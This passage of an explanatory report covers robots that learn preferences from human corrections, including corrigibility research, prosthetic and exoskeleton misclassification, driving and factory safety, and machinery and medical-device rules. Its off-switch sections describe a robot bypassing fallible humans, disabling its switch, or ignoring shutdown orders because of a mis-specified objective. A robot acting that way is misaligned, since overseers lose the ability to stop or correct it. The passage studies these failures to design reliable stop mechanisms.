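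In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage. This is a reason to give a robot too many features instead of too few, although Bobu and colleagues found that a long list of features makes it harder to notice when one is missing.

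Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, then counts how many it would have refused if each had been the only order it had received. If it would have refused more than a few, its features are probably wrong and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this protected robots with missing features without making the others perform worse. But a robot arm may receive fewer than ten orders in one task.

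*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that a robot can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a robot might represent setting a mug down and dropping it as the same action. It would predict every order correctly during the test, because it would register each "set it down" as that one action, but it would drop the mug when it started acting on its own.

### The off-switch game

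An order to stop is the most important order for a robot to obey. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot trying to serve a person has a reason to let that person switch it off. In their model, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is to carry the mug over the laptop, with the same scores and probabilities as in the table, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who decides correctly allows the plan when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting helps because the robot is uncertain and the person's decision gives it information before it acts. Simple averaging over objectives leaves out the value of that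 information.

The argument mainly requires that the robot be unsure about the goal and that the person be reasonably good at deciding. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting only if e is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure that its plan is good has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes mistakes. This can be sensible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But it is dangerous if the robot is sure only because its hypothesis space is too small.

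Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful plans. The model also covers only one decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that waiting for a person's approval may not be best, even if the person is perfectly rational, when each side has information the other lacks. In one example, an assistant has a program to delete files. Only the person knows which operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which system the program suits. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs older programs without asking and waits only with newer ones,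 which can crash an old system, the average is 1.75. A robot arm could be in a similar position if it detected that a cup was hot but the person didn't know. Surprisingly, giving the person more information can make it best to defer less.

#### A stop that doesn't depend on learning

Carey's main objection is that all these incentives depend on the robot's uncertainty being programmed correctly. In one example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, but a sign error makes the robot value it at 2 or 54. The robot therefore prefers this action to a safe one worth 1, even when the person orders it to shut down. If 10% of robots have the error and the action is harmful half the time, the expected loss from the harmful cases is 2.5, which is more than anyone can gain from the robot.

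A small, separate module that always carries out a shutdown order fixes this example and makes the robot worth 0.9 on average. The module works only if the robot can't avoid situations where the switch works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this problem with separate objectives, including one about whether the off switch still works. These objectives guarantee that the system accepts shutdown in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

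For a robot arm, these results support separating stop commands from other corrections. A wrong guess about how high to carry a mug is usually easy to fix, so the robot can infer the preferred height from a person's push. A stop button should work without any inference, since someone may need it because the robot has inferred the wrong thing. Designers still have to decide what the robot should do when the button is pressed, since freezing in place isn't always safe.

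### Showing what the robot has learned

A person can correct a robot's wrong guess sooner if they can see it, and the robot can show its guess by how it moves. In the earlier example of a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, a robot that swings left early shows that it is going for the mug, which gives the person more time to object. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves this way when it is confident and gives the person more control when it isn't. In user studies, people understood the robot's belief better and needed less effort to control it than with ordinary shared control.

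Other robots communicate through touch or a display. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) combines a headset that shows the shelves where the robot might put a cup with a wristband that prompts the person to guide it up or down. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) wraps an inflatable sleeve around the robot's arm. The sleeve's pressure rises with the robot's uncertainty about each part of the task, so people can feel where it needs help without looking away.

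*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes a study in which people taught a robot to assemble a chair. Each person worked without explicit feedback, with a computer screen that showed what the robot had learned, and with a headset and wristband that did the same. With either form of feedback, the robot made smaller errors and people rated it as more trustworthy and easier to understand. A plain screen may therefore be enough for some tasks.

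The form of the feedback still matters. A path shows what the robot will do but not the reason for it, which may be why naming a feature helped people more than acting out a path did in Merker and colleagues' study. But a display of the weights for height and tilt would not show that the robot has no feature for the laptop.

### Undoing a lesson

Once a person has spotted a wrong lesson, they need a way to remove it. Deleting one correction can create a new error, because later corrections may depend on it. In the mug example, the first push changed the weights from (0, 0) to (0.30, 0.10). Suppose the person then cancels the accidental 0.10 by pushing the arm away, and the weights become (0.30, 0). If they later delete the first push and the robot subtracts its effect, the weights become (0, −0.10), and the robot avoids the person even though they never wanted it to.

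*Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) examines this problem for neural networks that learn from several people. When one person's corrections had completely replaced the robot's actions, engineers could remove their influence by replaying the training log in its original order without that person's data. Retraining on the remaining data in a single pass failed because it lost that order. When the person and the robot had shared control, none of the methods tested could undo the corrections, because other people had responded to a robot that the removed person had already changed, and their own corrections carried that person's influence.

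The users in this study were simulated and perfectly consistent, the networks were small, and the differences were often close in size to random variation. Real people are less consistent, which could make their influence harder to trace. A detailed log is also a privacy risk, since it records the person who asked for removal. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) calls it an open challenge to ensure that a neural network doesn't repeat an unwanted behaviour it has learned.

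#### How long a lesson should last

If the robot forgets every correction at the end of a task, people have to repeat themselves, but the robot can't carry a wrong lesson into later tasks. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that remembers preferences between conversations. Someone can tell it how they like their sandwich, restart it, and later just ask for a sandwich. They can also revise the preference in another conversation. This suits preferences that people state in words, because they can revise them in words too. A preference the robot inferred from a push is harder to revise, since the person may not know that the robot inferred anything.

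The robot could also let its lessons fade. If the weight from a correction halved every week unless the person repeated it, a weight of 0.5 would fall to about 0.03 after four weeks. This would remove mistakes that nobody noticed, but also preferences that the person stopped mentioning because the robot already followed them. A gentler option is to keep the weight but let its uncertainty grow over time, as Losey and O'Malley's filter does.

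How long a permission or warning should last probably depends on how serious a mistake would be. An outdated permission is usually riskier than an outdated warning. For example, a robot that has permission to pass close to someone in a chair may keep doing so after a different person has sat down there. Permissions should therefore expire sooner than warnings, and the robot should link each permission to the person who gave it.

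## Misread intent in cars, assistive devices, surgery and factories

A robot arm that wrongly learns it may pass close to someone's chair will probably just spill coffee, but a motorised artificial leg that misreads its wearer's intent at the top of a staircase can make the wearer fall.

Much of the research on such falls concerns artificial legs and exoskeletons (powered frames that help people walk). Most of these devices recognise what the wearer is doing from a fixed list of activities, such as level walking or climbing stairs, and apply settings that engineers or clinicians chose beforehand. They don't learn an objective while someone is wearing them, so a misread step can cause a fall but won't leave the device with a false preference the next day.

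### Recognising the next step

A motorised knee has to bend slowly under the wearer's weight when they walk down stairs and stay firm on level ground. If the software misidentifies the activity, the knee may bend just as the wearer leans on it.

Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, tested whether muscle signals could help identify the wearer's activity. The five participants had above-knee amputations and wore prosthetic legs attached to an implant in the thigh bone. Electrodes on the skin recorded eight muscles in the remaining thigh, while other sensors recorded the leg's motion and the pressure under its heel. Each time the artificial foot touched or left the ground, the software took about 300 milliseconds of data, split it into four overlapping windows, classified each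 window and used the majority result. The data ran until 100 milliseconds after the foot had landed, so the software couldn't identify the activity before then.

On average, the software misread 5.7% of the changes between surfaces in recorded data and 11.6% when it worked live. The route included seven changes of surface, so 11.6% means about four mistakes in every five rounds. The average error was 1.2% for one person and 23% for another. Ahkami and colleagues think this may reflect differences in surgery, remaining muscle and walking style. Daily life would probably be harder, because participants trained the software on the same route that day and stepped onto each new surface with the artificial leg first.

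These mistakes could not make anyone fall, because participants wore their own unpowered prosthetic legs and the predictions appeared only on a researcher's screen. The study therefore measures how often the software was wrong, but not how a wrong prediction would have affected someone's balance.

One of the software's safeguards could also prolong a mistake. From level walking, the software could switch to any of the other four activities, but from those it could switch only back to level walking. This ruled out impossible changes, such as straight from climbing stairs to descending a ramp. But if the software misclassified the first step down a staircase as a ramp, its only options at the next event were "ramp" and "level", so it couldn't switch to "stairs" until the event after that, a full stride later.

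Mistakes are more common when the activity changes. In *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, able-bodied people wore sensors but no robotic device. The error rate was 1.25% during steady activity and 5.94% at changes. If 20 of a person's 1,000 steps are changes, these rates give an overall accuracy of 98.7%, even though the software misreads about one change in 17. Two earlier studies with a similar protocol had found about twice as many errors at changes. In the newer study, adding a single sensor to the other leg significantly reduced the errors.

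#### Software that adapts to its wearer

Some experimental software keeps learning while the person walks. *Real-Time Adaptation of an Artificial Neural Network for Transfemoral Amputees* describes a classifier that was trained on combined data from three people with above-knee amputations and then adapted to a fourth. Its error rate fell as low as 1.61%. Starting with the person's own data gave 0.9%, which was not significantly different, but it took an average of 7.5 more hours of training sessions.

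During use, the software learns which signals go with which activity, but not what the wearer prefers, such as a slower pace or a softer landing. If it labels a step onto a ramp as level walking and then trains on that label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

### What a wrong step does to the wearer

An error rate is a poor measure of danger because some errors barely affect the wearer. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a review, reports accuracies between 75% and 99%. It also describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues found that whether an error disturbed someone's stability while walking depended on when in the step it happened and how much it changed the mechanical work at the knee.

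The most common confusion, between ramps and level ground, is one of the milder ones, since the two need similar settings. Confusing level ground with a staircase going down is much more serious. According to another review, *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a wrong or late decision can at worst cause a "catastrophic loss of balance". A designer might therefore accept more errors on ramps in exchange for fewer on stairs, even if this lowered overall accuracy.

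Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, caused such errors on purpose. Seven people with above-knee amputations walked along an 8-metre path on a powered knee that runs impedance control, like the mug-carrying arm. For 200 milliseconds of one stride, the researchers replaced the knee's settings with

disturbed setting = level setting + s × (ramp setting − level setting)

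Suppose the knee's stiffness is 3 on level ground and 2.5 on a ramp. With s = 1, it drops to 2.5, as if the software had mistaken the floor for a ramp. With s = 4, it drops to 1, which makes the knee much softer. The researchers raised s until each person reported the intended effect at least twice, up to "significant instability with difficult recovery". Each person then went through about 168 of these disturbances while wearing a harness.

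The experiment shows that a fifth of a second of wrong settings can be enough to unbalance someone. But the researchers chose the size of each disturbance by its effect, so we can't infer how often a real misreading would unbalance someone. They also found that how unstable people felt was related to how the pressure moved along the sole of the foot and how the thigh and shin rotated about the knee. A future leg could use these measurements to detect that it had unsettled its wearer and switch to safer settings, without waiting for the wearer to do anything.

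By then the wearer may already be stumbling, and the leg also has to identify how they are trying to recover. People who trip usually either lift the caught foot over the obstacle or put it down early and step over with the other one. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* describes a powered knee that assists recovery. With three users, it eliminated knee buckling but did not reduce the rate of falls and failed recoveries compared with their usual unpowered legs. One participant often put her foot down before the knee had straightened. The researchers suggest that the leg may have been assisting a different recovery from the one she was attempting.

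#### What is in products

*Swing-phase detection of locomotive mode transitions* reports that two powered prosthetic legs, the Power Knee and the Empower ankle, were in clinical use. The Power Knee uses fixed rules to detect changes of terrain from motion and load sensors. Ahkami and colleagues write that no commercial leg yet uses muscle signals. Sweat, shifting electrodes and movement between the leg and its socket make those signals unreliable.

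Many commercial devices have avoided the problem by letting the wearer choose the activity. This is less convenient than automatic recognition, but the wearer knows which setting to expect before putting weight on the leg.

### Exoskeletons and the injury record

An exoskeleton must also recognise activities, and it applies force to the wearer's joints. If it mistakes stairs for level ground, it may swing the leg forward when the wearer needs to lift it. In *Level-Ground and Stair Adaptation for Hip Exoskeletons*, seven people wore an exoskeleton that recognised steady walking on level ground with 98.1% accuracy, climbing stairs with 97.3% and descending them with 95.8%. For two of them, accuracy was below 90% in one of the stair activities.

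An exoskeleton can also have the wrong objective, as the mug-carrying arm can. Researchers often tune the assistance to reduce the energy a person uses, but *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) cites evidence that this alone may not help people react to a disturbance. Few exoskeletons are designed specifically to prevent falls, partly because no single measure captures balance and the available measures often conflict. The paper combines several of them into one score, but somebody still has to decide how to combine them.

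Some researchers now tune exoskeletons to their wearers' preferences, which comes closer to learning an objective from a person. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on preference-based Bayesian optimisation. This technique generally has a person compare two settings at a time and uses each answer to choose the next pair. If the comparisons take place on a smooth treadmill, the wearer might honestly prefer a setting that feels light but makes it harder to recover from a trip. Their answers wouldn't account for tripping, which is the situation that matters most.

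#### Documented injuries

Some falls in exoskeletons have involved software. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, a 2015 review, reports that two people fell a total of three times because of "mechanical programming errors". A third person fell more than ten times because specialised crutches malfunctioned. An overhead tether caught all three. A later review, *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, seems to describe the same study but attributes only one fall, while standing up, to a programming error. Neither review shows whether the software misread what the wearer was trying to do.

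Fractures are the most serious injuries in these studies. Two occurred in a randomised trial, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, when participants first stood up and stepped. Neither participant fell. X-ray reports suggested that both may already have had undiagnosed heel bone fractures. The researchers then began X-raying people's feet before enrolling them, and no more device-related fractures occurred. Serious adverse events were about as common in the exoskeleton group (15.4%) as in the standard-care group (16.9%).

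A smaller study of people with spinal cord injuries, *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions. Assessors attributed eight of them to the exoskeleton. None was serious, and nobody fell.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also collects reports of medical device problems in a public database called MAUDE. According to *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, He and colleagues searched MAUDE and the published literature and found exoskeleton malfunctions, skin and tissue damage, and two fractures.

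None of these trials and reviews traces an injury to a device that had learned a wrong objective while someone was using it. This is weak evidence about the safety of such learning, because the devices mostly followed fixed programs. Also, only 36 of the 87 studies in the later review gave any information about adverse effects. When a report records a fall as a malfunction or a programming error, readers can't tell what the software had inferred about the wearer.

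### Cars, wheelchairs and feeding arms

When a driver puts force on the steering wheel of a partly automated car, they may want to change lanes, avoid something or take over completely, or they may just be resting a hand on the wheel.

A driver might move 80 cm towards the centre line to give a cyclist more room. If lane-keeping software treats this as drifting, it steers the car back. At a sideways speed of half a metre per second, the extra room is gone in 1.6 seconds. The main safeguard is the driver, who can hold the wheel against the software if they notice in time and the software yields.

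A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which support steering and speed together, relies on the same safeguard. The driver remains responsible and must monitor the road and the system at all times, and the system must not reduce road safety or the driver's control. This safeguard works best for errors the driver can feel immediately. If the car also learned from steering, it could infer from the way the driver steered around the cyclist that this driver prefers to be near the centre line, and the driver might not notice the error until a lorry approached from the other direction.

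This case remains hypothetical. QuickLAP's car, which learned preferences from steering and speech, drove only in simulators. Partly automated cars have had fatal crashes on the road, but when a driver stops watching or software misses an obstacle, that is a different kind of failure from learning the wrong preference.

An ordinary powered wheelchair goes where the joystick points, so it doesn't need to infer a destination. Shared control, in which software helps steer, could make driving easier for someone with a tremor, but the software might choose the wrong destination. Suppose a person steers towards a light switch beside a doorway, and the software infers that they want to go through the door. The chair is 70 cm wide and the doorway 80 cm, which leaves 5 cm on each side. If the person keeps steering towards the switch and the chair enters the doorway 5 degrees off course at 1 metre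 per second, it reaches the frame in about 0.6 seconds and could trap a hand on the armrest. A lower speed near obstacles would give the person more time to react, and a bumper that cuts the motors would work even if the software never detected its mistake.

A feeding arm has to infer when the person is ready as well as what they want to eat. It might treat an open mouth as a request for the next bite when the person is about to speak. A fork 5 cm away, moving at 10 cm per second, arrives in half a second, too soon for many people with limited movement to turn away. They may also be unable to push the arm back, which is the usual way to correct a robot. The arm could stop short of the mouth so that the person can lean forward to take the food. Someone who can't lean forward could confirm each bite with a switch. A soft fork and a low force limit would reduce the harm if the arm still misread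 them.

These wheelchair and feeding examples are also hypothetical. The experiments with assistive arms described earlier measured time, effort and task success, and many of their participants were able-bodied. They provide evidence that a wrong target wastes people's effort, but no evidence of how often it would hurt someone who depends on the arm.

### Surgical robots and factory arms

Most surgical robots follow the surgeon's hands. The surgeon moves a pair of controllers, and the robot repeats the movement on a smaller scale, so a 3 cm hand movement might move the instrument 1 cm. The robot doesn't infer what the surgeon is trying to do, so it can't misread the surgeon's intent, although its parts can still fail.

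The risk appears when the software starts to help. Suppose a system guides the instrument along a planned cut, and the surgeon steers away because a blood vessel isn't where the scan showed it. If the software treats this as an unsteady hand, it pulls the instrument back towards the plan. At 5 millimetres per second, the instrument would reach a vessel 2 millimetres away in 0.4 seconds. A cut can't be undone, so the surgeon needs to be able to turn the guidance off immediately, for example by releasing a pedal.

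Learning from the surgeon's corrections would make this harder to assess. A surgeon may leave the planned line because of this patient's anatomy, a personal habit or a slip. The feature difference would be the same in each case, but only the habit should affect the next operation.

In a factory, a worker may guide a robot arm by hand or work beside it. Suppose the arm passes parts to the worker, and its software learns that a hand reaching forwards means the worker wants the next part. The worker then reaches for a dropped screw, and the arm swings a heavy part towards the worker's hand. Here too the injury is hypothetical, but conventional industrial robots have killed people who were within their reach when they moved.

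Factories can protect workers without inferring anything about their intentions. One way is to stop the arm whenever a person comes too close:

stopping distance needed = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + distance the arm travels before it stops

Suppose a worker's hand moves towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the hand at 0.5. If the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes evenly over 0.2 seconds, the hand covers 48 cm and the arm 10 cm, so the system has to trigger the stop when the hand is 58 cm away. This distance protects the worker whether they want a part or a screw. If engineers let the arm come closer whenever its software predicted that the hand was about to withdraw, a wrong prediction would leave the arm too little distance to stop.

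### Rules for robots that change after sale

Safety rules for robots mostly deal with hazards, such as excessive force or a failure to stop. A wrongly learned preference can be a hazard or just a nuisance, depending on the situation. Different rules also apply to factory arms, household arms and artificial legs.

#### International standards

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The first part covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. The second covers building the robot into a working installation, including its operation and maintenance. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, the revision clarified the requirements for functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions work when needed. It also introduced two classes of robot, a maximum-force test for one of them, and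 cybersecurity requirements. The new edition includes rules for robots that work alongside people, which were previously in a separate document.

ANSI's list of the main changes doesn't mention learning. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the second part now separates the robot's application from the cell around it. A company might assess the risks of an application in which the arm passes parts at waist height. If workers' corrections later teach the arm to pass them at face height, the company would need to know that the application had changed before it could reassess it.

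ISO 10218 doesn't apply to medical robots, artificial limbs, service robots or consumer products. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), which covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. A replacement that covers service robots more broadly had reached its final draft by June 2026. ISO's summary of the draft includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots. Rehabilitation robots that count as medical devices have their own standard for basic safety and essential performance, IEC 80601-2-78.

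A household robot arm could stay within a limit on contact force and still carry a mug closer to someone than they want. To prevent this, a standard would also have to specify how the robot should test its learning with the person.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, deals with learning more directly. It will apply from 20 January 2027, a date that a 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy, the manufacturer has to:

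- assess the hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve;
- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space;
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe;
- enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function, and the storage of that data for a year.

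For all control systems, the manufacturer must also prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

A weight that changes after a push seems to be a setting of this kind. If a higher weight on closeness to the person could make the arm carry hot coffee over their lap, the manufacturer would have to prevent that change. If the new weight only made the arm carry the mug higher than the person liked, the regulation would probably allow the change.

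How a manufacturer could show this depends on what the robot learns. If an arm has two weights between −1 and 1, the manufacturer could check them in steps of 0.1 by simulating all 441 combinations in a range of rooms. A pretrained policy with billions of parameters can't be checked this way, so its manufacturer would have to rely more on limits outside the network, such as a safety filter.

Some of the ergonomic requirements are also relevant to misread intent. Where applicable, a self-evolving machine has to respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example through words, gestures or movements, and communicate what it is going to do and why. This could encourage manufacturers to use the displays and expressive movements that researchers have tested. But a robot could announce "I am carrying the mug around you" without revealing that it has learned a lasting preference. Manufacturers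 should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is awkward for methods that learn from silence, because they need someone to keep watching.

The record of decisions exists so that the manufacturer can show a national authority that the machine complies, so this provision gives an owner no way to look up what a robot has learned about them. If the software that learns preferences has no safety function, its decisions don't have to be in the record.

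The regulation also leaves it unclear which machines count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the term to include most machine learning, even systems that stop learning before sale. On that reading, a fixed classifier and an arm that learns from every push would face the same extra requirements, although only the arm can learn a new mistake at home. An independent body must assess any self-evolving component that performs a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. But this assessment happens before sale, and the component may not learn a wrong preference until months later.

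#### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act sets additional duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
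| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. A commentary on the change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to a year and a half after January 2027, manufacturers may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines without the more detailed requirements for AI.

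The new definition of a safety component may determine whether these requirements apply to a robot that learns preferences. Under the amendment's introductory text, AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience has no safety function. Software that learns how someone likes their coffee carried seems to fit this description. But the definition also includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. If the arm learns from an accidental push and later scalds someone, its manufacturer could argue that the software worked as designed and so didn't malfunction. The definition doesn't settle whether software has failed if it calculates correctly but infers a preference the person doesn't have.

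#### Medical devices in the United States

A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a new marketing application, which may particularly suit devices that evolve over time (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA first issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

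According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains a description of the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a powered knee might propose software that starts the knee's bend up to 30 milliseconds earlier or later to suit each wearer. The maker would have to explain how it would test the adjustment and what could go wrong, such as the knee bending too early on stairs.

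This suits changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, such as an adjustment within a range of 30 milliseconds. It is harder to plan for a preference that nobody has thought of, or for software that treats a wearer's limp as a request. Testing could show that the adjustment keeps wearers stable on average, even if the leg has adjusted wrongly to one wearer's limp. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by having the leg return to its original settings if the wearer starts to stumble more often, and by letting the wearer or a clinician undo the adjustment.
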